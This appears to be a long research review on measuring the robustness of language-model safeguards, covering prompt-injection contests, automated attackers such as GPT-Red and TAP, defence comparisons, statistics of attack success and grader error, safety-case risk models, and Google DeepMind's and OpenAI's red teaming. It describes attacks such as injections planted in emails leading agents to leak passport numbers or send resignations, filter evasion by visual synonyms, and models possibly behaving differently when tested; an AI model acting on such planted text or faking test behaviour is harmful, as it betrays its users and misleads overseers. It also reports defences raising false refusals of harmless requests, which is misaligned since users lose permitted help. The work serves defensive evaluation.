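Static tests are more useful for rejecting a defence than for choosing one. On Qwen, a defence that adds simulated deletion characters to the user's message scored 34.0%, the same as no defence. If a defence does nothing against old public attacks, there is little reason to run an adaptive test on it. This only works if the attacks in the static set are strong enough. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped two other well-known sets because their attacks succeeded against the undefended models only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, which left almost nothing for a defence to improve.

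### Which defences held up best?

Checks on the model's output held up better than instructions telling the model how to behave. In the layered defence, most of the improvement over spotlighting alone came from the output check. On Qwen, the fixed prompts succeeded on 20.3% of behaviours with spotlighting alone, 18.3% with the self-reminder added, and 9.7% with the output check added as well. Instructions also tend to fail on the same behaviours. Under adaptive attack on Qwen, 73% of the behaviours that got past spotlighting also got past the self-reminder.

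The April 2026 experiment by Deep and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, and only two leaked nothing. One was the output filter, which runs in ordinary application code outside the model, and the other combined all the defences, including that filter. The researchers ran each of these two configurations three times, with 5,000 attacks per run. They report 15,000 attacks in total, though six such runs would make 30,000.

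The filter and the scoring program both checked only for exact text, so the zero result applies only to word-for-word leaks. Exact matching also works only when developers know in advance what text to look for. They can search for a known password, but they can't list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Each one did when used alone, but they also tested all of them together, without the output filter. In 5,000 attacks, this combination leaked 23 times, and the worst leak scored 0.10, which is too low to contain a whole secret. These weak defences did much better together than any of them did alone, but Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters. The two studies used different attacks and goals, so it is hard to say when combining defences helps.

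The same team also compared three commercial models with only their built-in protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which also contained all three. Each model played both attacker and defender, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because it was a less effective attacker, and the round counts don't show how much harder it is to attack.

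### People and programs

In 2025, people still had an advantage over automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues compared their search program with the players in their contest on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The players broke all 29, while the program broke 69%. This comparison favours the players, because hundreds of them may have tried each scenario and only one had to succeed, whereas the program had one run at each.

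Only three players attempted all 29 scenarios. The best player broke 75% of them, slightly more than the program, and the other two broke fewer than the program. The players therefore probably reached a perfect collective score in large part because a variety of people took part. Running the program several times from different starting points would have made the comparison fairer, because its results varied widely between runs.

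Success rates per attempt are even harder to interpret. In the same contest, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with no defence, and 43.7% succeeded against spotlighting. Spotlighting is unlikely to have made the model that much easier to attack. Players differed in skill, chose how much effort to put into each challenge, and earned more points for shortening an attack that already worked, so a few successful players could raise the rate by resubmitting variations.

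*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, held in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and did not reveal this to the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that players were running out of ideas.

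Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then used these scenarios to test automated attackers. They removed the human-written attacks and asked AI models to write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human players on average when it wrote a single attack without trying it out first. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained as an attacker, did best. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

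That is a large reversal in less than a year, but the scoring may have changed as well. Wallace and colleagues describe their figures as averages, whereas Nasr and colleagues gave the whole group of players credit if any one of them succeeded. A group scored that way can do much better than its average member. GPT-Red also belongs to OpenAI, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the test.

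Attacks from the human contest have since stopped working on some newer models. When OpenAI reran them against GPT-5.6, none succeeded. GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts on the contest scenarios, but GPT-5.6 was best prepared for this test because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the contest arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. It suggests that human red teaming may be close to its limit.

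Replays use the contest attacks as a static test set, though. They show that these old human attacks have stopped working, but not that a new model would withstand a skilled person, who would write new ones.

Kurakin and colleagues then showed that new attacks still work. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make an agent perform an unrelated but harmless action, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. Because the actions are harmless, the test measures whether the agent ignores planted instructions rather than whether it refuses dangerous ones. In each scenario, sixteen AI agents in eight teams of two attacked the target, sharing notes and copying each other's best ideas. Together they could query the target up to 320 times. The table gives the share of scenarios in which they succeeded.

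| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 1% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon failed in a third of scenarios against the stronger attacker with the full budget, but a tester who used only the weaker attacker would have concluded that it was almost immune. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the stronger attacker converged faster on promising ideas and was better at making the planted action look like a required step in the user's task.

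The study included no human attackers, so it can't show whether people would have found the same failures. By late 2026, the best automated attackers did better than the average contest player on standard prompt-injection scenarios. But none of these comparisons gave skilled people and automated attackers the same target, time and number of attempts.

### Does the attacker need unlimited resources?

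Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a well-resourced attacker, but many of their attacks needed few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with either spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches, but they weaken the common objection to adaptive testing that no real attacker has unlimited resources.

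The jailbreak experiment also needed little computing power. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per behaviour on a consumer graphics card, and all eight adaptive runs took about 165 hours. An individual could run an experiment this size, and so could almost any company that deploys such a model.

The objection is stronger when it concerns information and access. Contest players could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to find out or guess, which is why Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Practicing on a free model may not help the attacker much either, because attacks carried over poorly from small open models to GPT-5.

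Against the strongest models, the attacker's own ability now also limits how often attacks succeed. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, got past Gemini 4 Argon in no more than about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. Gemini 4 Argon itself did better as the attacker, running without the safety classifiers that might stop an ordinary customer from using it this way. This advantage may not last, since open models keep improving.

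Most of these experiments also tested less than a full product. For their main results, Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models. They left those defences on in a smaller test, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash and the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios as Nasr and colleagues. A publicly available attack tool succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios, and a version of Kurakin and colleagues' own attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. These success rates are far below the 97% to 99% in the main results for the same model, but the smaller test also had a much smaller budget, a weaker attacker and different goals. The outer defences probably account for some of the difference, but the test can't show how much.

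A defence that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth having. Under adaptive attack, the layered defence cut attackers' success rate by 29 points on Qwen and 36 points on Llama, compared with the undefended models. Nasr and colleagues likewise consider filters useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A defence that forces an attacker to make more attempts also gives account monitoring more chances to detect the attack.

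The layered defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On a set of harmless requests worded to look suspicious, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Ordinary requests would cause fewer, because the set is designed to provoke refusals. The trade-off also worsened with each further layer. On Qwen, the self-reminder cut adaptive attack success by 11.7 points for every extra point of false refusals, spotlighting by 6.3 and the layered defence by 2.9. Most of the false refusals came from the protective instructions rather than the output check, so Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that a combination with fewer false refusals may be possible.

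## How do attack results become an estimate of risk?

An attack success rate measures how often attacks succeeded in a test. Risk is the harm to expect once the system is in use. It also depends on how many people attack the system, how long they persist, what they gain from a success and what they do with it. A chatbot that swears in response to 1% of attempts poses almost no risk, but one that helps with a biological weapon at the same rate is dangerous, because a determined person can try hundreds of times.

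In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate, much as a poll of a thousand people estimates opinion in a whole country. To know what the rate estimates, a reader needs to know what counted as success, which harmful goals the attackers had, what conditions they worked under, and how the testers combined several attempts at the same goal. The team found a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% on the same model, but the first had 392 attempts at each goal and the second had one.

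### The effect of repeated attempts

Suppose an attack has the same probability $p$ of succeeding each time, and no attempt affects the next. The probability that all $k$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a probability $p$ = 1% of succeeding. The chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400, although the attack hasn't improved.

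Repeating a request can work as an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, the grader counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods tested in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Anyone who presents a new jailbreak should compare it with an equal number of plain repeats.

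The formula overestimates the attacker's success rate in all eight configurations of the jailbreak experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues. On Qwen, for example, their layered defence let through 9.7% of the fixed prompts. With that figure as $p$, the formula predicts a 64% success rate after ten attempts, but the attacker succeeded on 45.0% of behaviours.

| Model and defence | One fixed prompt | Predicted after ten attempts | Observed after ten attempts |
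|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 34.0% | 98% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, self-reminder | 23.3% | 93% | 60.3% |
| Qwen, spotlighting | 20.3% | 90% | 56.7% |
| Qwen, layered | 9.7% | 64% | 45.0% |
| Llama, none | 21.7% | 91% | 47.7% |
| Llama, self-reminder | 8.0% | 57% | 16.3% |
| Llama, spotlighting | 7.0% | 52% | 31.3% |
| Llama, layered | 4.0% | 34% | 11.7% |

The main reason is probably that some behaviours are much harder to obtain than others. If half of them were impossible to obtain and attempts at the other half succeeded 20% of the time, the average success rate would be 10% per attempt. After ten attempts at each behaviour, the attacker would have obtained only 45% of them, because repetition doesn't help with the impossible half. These numbers are invented, but they show that differences in difficulty could account for the whole gap.

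The repeat run on 100 behaviours supports this explanation, because only about a quarter of the outcomes changed. If all the behaviours had been equally hard, chance alone should have changed about 40% of outcomes on the undefended model and 50% with the layered defence.

The attempts were not independent either, because the attacker could learn from a failure or keep pursuing a bad idea. The 9.7% also came from benchmark prompts, whereas the attacker wrote its own. The attacker's success rate on the first attempt was within 7 percentage points of the benchmark figure, but moving $p$ by 7 points in either direction would change the prediction from 64% to 24% or 84%.

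A better method gives each request its own probability. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of the numbers that set its shape, $\alpha$, is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If $S_n$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, the predicted share after a larger number $N$ is

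$$S_N = 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that 84% will succeed within 1,000 when $\alpha$ is 0.4, but 68% when $\alpha$ is 0.1. In experiments, predictions for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Attacks also benefited from repetition at different rates. An attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, but better by the fifteenth.

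The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some behaviours succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never did in 100, so its model adds a group of behaviours that can never succeed. Under a plain Beta distribution, every behaviour eventually succeeds with enough attempts. A hundred failures can't show which model is right, since a behaviour with a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt would usually fail a hundred times too.

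All these predictions assume that the attacker keeps using the same method. They don't account for a new idea at attempt 200, or a sudden jump like those in the long runs by Deep and colleagues.

### What a clean result proves

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. It does rule out high rates, because a high rate would probably have produced at least one success. The usual upper bound is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

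$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is just under 1%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, puts the number of clean trials needed at 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Reducing the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

A bound of 1% per attempt may not be very reassuring. If the true rate were 1% for every request, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

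The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If all 300 attempts are rewordings of one trick, testers learn little about any other trick. A bound based on the old template that never worked against GPT-5 Mini would have been correct for that template but badly misleading as a bound on attacks in general.

The value of $n$ can be hard to determine. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looks at how AI developers report zero or near-zero results in their evaluations. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while a report on Google's Gemini describes tests that allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task's difficulty. None of these counts can simply replace $n$ in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is worse, because it may be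 a small number rounded down.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean result, one with no harmful responses, should change someone's estimate of the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 1% or 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the size of one well-known static set, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If the rate is instead either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. A static set of ordinary size can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

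A skilled adaptive attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than a static test. Kaur gives an example with invented numbers, in which a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. A static test for harms at the 0.1% level would need about 4,400 prompts to raise the odds as much. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe systems, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because it would probably beat almost any system, safe or unsafe.

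A failed attack is informative only if the team that tried it would probably have broken a weaker system. Developers rarely know whether this is true of their red team. They could find out by giving the team an older version of the system, or one with a known vulnerability, without telling the team that it is weaker.

### When the grader is wrong

Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of real successes but also wrongly flags 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed and the grader catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is 288 out of 10,000, or 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the reported successes are false. In general,

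$$\text{reported rate} = c\,s + f(1 - s)$$

where $s$ is the true success rate, $c$ is the share of successes the grader catches and $f$ is the share of failures it wrongly flags. When real successes are rare, $f$ matters most because there are so many failures to misjudge.

A tester who knows $c$ and $f$ can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that is equivalent to

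$$s = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{c - f}$$

and recommends estimating the grader's error rates from a set of responses with known labels. In the example, the correction recovers the true 1%. It is fragile at low rates, though. If the tester believes $f$ is 2.5% when it is really 2%, the corrected rate falls to about 0.4%, and an estimate of 3% makes the answer negative. To measure a rare failure, someone usually has to read the flagged responses.

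Each extra attempt gives the grader another chance to count a failed attack as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly count about 39.5% of goals as successes given 50 chances at each, assuming its mistakes are independent. At a 2% rate, ten chances would produce false successes on 18% of goals. Some of the increase from 9.7% to 45.0% in the layered-defence experiment may therefore be grader error. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that comparisons between their conditions are unaffected because the same classifier graded everything. But the classifier had up to ten chances to make a false alarm on each behaviour in the adaptive test and only one in the static test.

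Graders make enough mistakes to matter. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated graders with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. The other three graders, all small general-purpose chat models, wrongly flagged few responses but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful ones.

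Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the share of the grader's flags that are correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) makes the same correction, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction works only if harmful responses are about as common in the new test as in the labelled set, and they made up about 45% of Gao's labelled set. If only 1% of responses were harmful and the grader made errors at the same rates, more than 90% of its flags would be wrong.

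Grader error can also distort comparisons between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The reported failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader tends to raise false alarms on one system and miss failures on the other.

Graders sometimes disagree because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that only looked for phrases of refusal gave this attack a 96.0% success rate, while one that judged how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%. On one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final responses just translated the request back into English, which neither refused the request nor helped with it.

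### Effort, reach and severity

The time an attack takes is often more useful for decisions about risk than the share of attempts that succeed. A common measure is the number of expert hours before the first break. Suppose ten testers each work until they break the system or reach 40 hours, and two succeed, after 10 and 30 hours. The team worked 360 hours in total, or 180 hours per break. Averaging only the two successful times gives 20 hours, which leaves out the 320 hours the other eight testers spent without finding a break. A report should give every tester's hours, including those who failed.

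The time to the first break is also a poor guide to the time needed for the next. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as an easy, repeatable way of rewriting any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Suppose one defence takes 5 hours to beat for each new request, and another takes 100 hours to beat once but then fails on every request. An attacker who needs answers to 50 questions would need 250 hours against the first defence but only 100 against the second, even though the second looks 20 times as strong by time to first break. Testers should therefore try a successful method on other requests before they move on.

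The severity of a successful attack depends first on what the testers asked for. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. A high success rate on such a set is mostly evidence that the requests were poorly chosen.

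The answers also differ in how useful they are. StrongREJECT, a published grading method that Nguyen and colleagues adapted, gives a refusal zero and bases the score for any other answer on two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing it is. An answer can get high ratings for both and still be wrong. One definition of success also won't suit every kind of misuse, because a recipe that doesn't work may be harmless, while a threatening letter does harm however little information it contains. Clymer and colleagues instead grade each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with what the same model would have provided without safeguards.

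All these measures need to be reported with a false refusal rate. A model's refusal rate on plainly worded unsafe requests is less useful because it doesn't show how well the model resists attack. Bayoumi and colleagues report that Qwen refused 88.5% of unsafe requests with no jailbreak when it had no defence, and 90.0% with the layered defence. But the layered defence reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by 29 percentage points.

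### From red-team hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and aims to build such cases for AI misuse.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out how a developer might use red-team results to judge its safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, then lists the safeguards. It gathers evidence that they work, including the red-team results, and plans how to reassess them regularly. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or review it. The principles don't include a formula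 for how many hours of attack the safeguards must withstand.

Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, offer one. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that a chatbot adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. The attackers are novices who work alone, have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The chatbot has refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates the defences every day.

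Specialists in the threat first write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. Testers then try to get useful answers from the protected chatbot, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has gotten answered against the hours spent. Real account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer just tells testers when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer combines the results into $E(r)$, the extra time an attacker needs to get $r$ requests past the safeguards.

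The next step is to estimate how this delay affects the attackers. Expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of people who try each year and $D$ is the average damage if one succeeds. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time these people are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. The developer calculates $R$ with the protected chatbot and again with no chatbot. The difference is the harm the chatbot adds.

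Experts estimate $p(t)$ for people without a chatbot, and use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate it for people with an unprotected one. The red team's results then link the unprotected chatbot to the protected one:

$$p_{\text{protected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

$Q$ is the number of requests an attacker makes per day when nothing slows them down. Both sides of the equation describe an attacker who has received answers to the same $r$ requests and so has the same chance of success. With safeguards, getting those answers takes $E(r)$ longer.

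As an invented example, suppose 100 people try each year, of whom 90 give up after 30 days and 10 after 100 days. Safeguards slow the work so that 30 days' progress takes 100 days. The 90 who stop after 30 days then make only nine days' progress, less than the two weeks needed in the model for any chance of success.

| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 100 days | Expected successes per year |
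|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Unprotected chatbot | 2% | 10% | 2.8 |
| Protected chatbot | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |

The unprotected chatbot adds 2.7 successful attacks per year, and the protected one adds 0.1. Multiplying each rate by $D$ gives the expected harm per year. The safeguards in this example work because most attackers give up before spending the extra time needed to succeed, even though the safeguards are not especially hard to beat.

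The estimate can become outdated after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working and give the developer a month to respond if the risk approaches the limit. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to use what they learned.

### Where the argument could fail

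The red team measures only the delay. Experts estimate the number of attackers, their patience and the damage they could do, and nobody has good data on any of these for rare catastrophes. If 20 people in the example were willing to spend 100 days instead of 10, the added risk would double. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is more reliable when a developer uses it to compare two sets of safeguards for the same chatbot, because $a$ and $D$ then affect both results equally.

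The equation for the protected chatbot is also flawed because it assumes that attackers keep trying to get past the safeguards however long that takes. Very strong safeguards would therefore make the estimated risk lower than with no chatbot at all, even though an attacker could give up on the chatbot and work without it. Comparing the success curves with the protected chatbot and without a chatbot, and using the higher one at each point, would fix this.

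Some threats don't fit the model, because it describes projects that take weeks and many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply where a few answers could cause great harm or where the harm would come too quickly for the developer to react. A prompt injection, for example, has to work only once to send someone's inbox to a stranger. For that kind of attack, it would make more sense to estimate how often the agent will read hostile text, how often the text will succeed and what it could make the agent do.

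The argument also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues thought in May 2025 that language models couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer would have to make that judgement again for a current model. Kaur points out that if a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, more tests of the same kind may add little evidence.

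The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible route. A developer could instead argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards, or work on making society better able to withstand an attack. The argument from capability avoids having to measure safeguards, but it stops working once the model is capable enough to be dangerous without them.

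### Do hired testers resemble real attackers?

If the testers are slower than real attackers, $E(r)$ is too high and the estimated risk is too low. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for. They would hire contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and replace those who do much worse than the others. Contractors would not be allowed to own shares in the developer. A bounty scheme open to the public could also bring in a wider range of methods.

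The testers get some advantages that a real attacker would lack. They can attempt the requests in any order and start with the easiest. They can also submit an answer every few minutes and learn how good it is, whereas a novice might waste weeks on a wrong one. Other conditions slow the testers down. For example, they can't use stolen identities to open accounts, so experts have to estimate how much time that would save a real attacker.

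An experienced tester is probably faster than a novice, but a public chatbot faces many people, and even unskilled ones sometimes get lucky. Suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a universal jailbreak. A team of 20 would have a 2% chance of finding one, while 10,000 members of the public would almost certainly find one. If one of them posts it online, every novice can use it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues let their testers search the internet for jailbreaks after release and even buy them on black markets. That helps the developer respond quickly, but the estimate made before release can't include a jailbreak that nobody has found yet.

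Skill at evading filters is also different from knowledge of the subject. A trained chemist might split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless, and a jailbreak specialist might not know which questions to ask. The safety case covers only novice attackers, so it needs a separate argument about experts.

Testers' motivation is harder to match to that of real attackers. A contractor may get bored or stop when the money runs out, while someone with a grudge may continue for months. Once the system is in use, the developer can compare its testers' results with the attacks that account monitoring detects. If real users get past the safeguards faster than the testers did, the risk estimate was too low. If they appear to be slower, that is weaker evidence that the estimate was too high, because monitoring may have missed the fastest attackers.

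## What do internal and external testers each find?

Internal teams find many failures early, mostly by trying variations on attacks they already have in mind, and can fix them before release. External testers have repeatedly broken systems that had already been tested internally, sometimes by combining a weakness in the model with an ordinary software flaw. It is hard to tell which group is better because developers rarely give both the same system, access and time.

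An internal team can read the code of the defences, watch the model's private reasoning and attack a prototype that the company isn't ready to show outsiders. It can also attack the same system again the day after a repair. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest using internal testers early, to work out what external testers should focus on, and wherever legal problems or trade secrets make external testing impractical.

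### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. People produced the first successful injections in its test environment by hand. Manual testing soon became too slow because the model changed quickly and its responses varied between runs, so the team built programs that could attack every new version.

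In these tests, the attacker tries to steal private information. For example, a user might mention a passport number in a conversation and later ask Gemini to summarise an email. The attacker wrote that email and included an instruction telling Gemini to send them the number. The attacker doesn't know the number or what else the user has said, so the same text has to work in many different conversations. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 artificial conversations, tuned the attacks on some of them and measured success on 500 others.

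Three programs searched for the best text:

- **Actor-Critic** uses one language model to write an injection and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely the target is to take the harmful action.
- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that make the harmful action more likely.
- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) needs only the target's replies. It measures how far each reply is from the exact command the attacker wants, so an attempt that triggers the right action but leaves out the passport number counts as a near miss.

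In every scenario, at least one program found a text that worked in more than 70% of conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

The team then tried eight defences, one at a time, against all three programs. In 16 of the 24 pairings, attacks tuned against the defended model did at least as well as attacks tuned against the undefended one. In the other eight they did worse, and Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the programs a confusing signal, much like the spoiled gradients in image classifiers, without making the model safer. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack. One of the best defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate to 10.8% in the calendar scenario, but it would also hinder a user who wanted Gemini to share a passport number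 with an airline.

For Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of variations on successful attacks and trained the model to ignore them and continue the user's task. The training covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, which let the team check whether the model also learned to resist attacks involving a tool it hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often the best text each program found succeeded in stealing a passport number.

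| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |

Training stopped almost all the random-token attacks, but attacks in readable English still worked about half the time, and TAP was nearly as effective on the calendar as before. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably limited the improvement, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better. Adding the warning to the trained model lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%.

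Shi and colleagues first ran a static test, replaying 1,799 prompts containing attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18% isn't directly comparable with TAP's 94.6%, because the replay covered a different mix of scenarios.

These results are for the smaller Flash models without the outer defences of Google's products. Outsiders later attacked the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt-injection contest of late 2025, where attacks succeeded against it more often than against any other model. The internal team had already found that Gemini 2.5 was vulnerable, but nobody knew how to fix the problem completely.

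### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI had worked on its defences long before the launch in October 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that users were posting successful prompt injections within days. One of them hid "copy to clipboard" actions in the buttons of a web page, so an agent that clicked a button could copy an attacker's text to its user's clipboard.

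OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retry several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to customers, so an outsider has less information.

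Earlier automated attackers mostly produced simple failures, such as an agent printing a particular phrase. This attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks with tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

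OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve the defences around the model, and can add techniques it sees real attackers using. This kind of repair loop is much easier to run inside a company, because the company controls the attacker, the model and the release.

According to OpenAI, its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This is good evidence that internal automation adds to what human testers find. However, OpenAI doesn't give success rates from before or after the repair, or say how many of the attacks reported by outsiders the automated attacker failed to find. It could have missed more known strategies than it found new ones.

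### What OpenAI wants from outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues list discovering new risks as one of four purposes of external red teaming. For example, outside testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated attacker would have been unlikely to find this, because someone has to recognise the imitation as a failure before writing a rule to score it.

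Another purpose is to stress-test defences. Testers got past the image generator DALL-E's block on sexual images by describing things that look like the forbidden subject, a technique the paper calls visual synonyms. OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Outsiders can also supply specialist knowledge. For example, scientists judged how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments and handle questions of laboratory safety. The remaining purpose is independent assessment, which the paper says reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest, though it gives no example.

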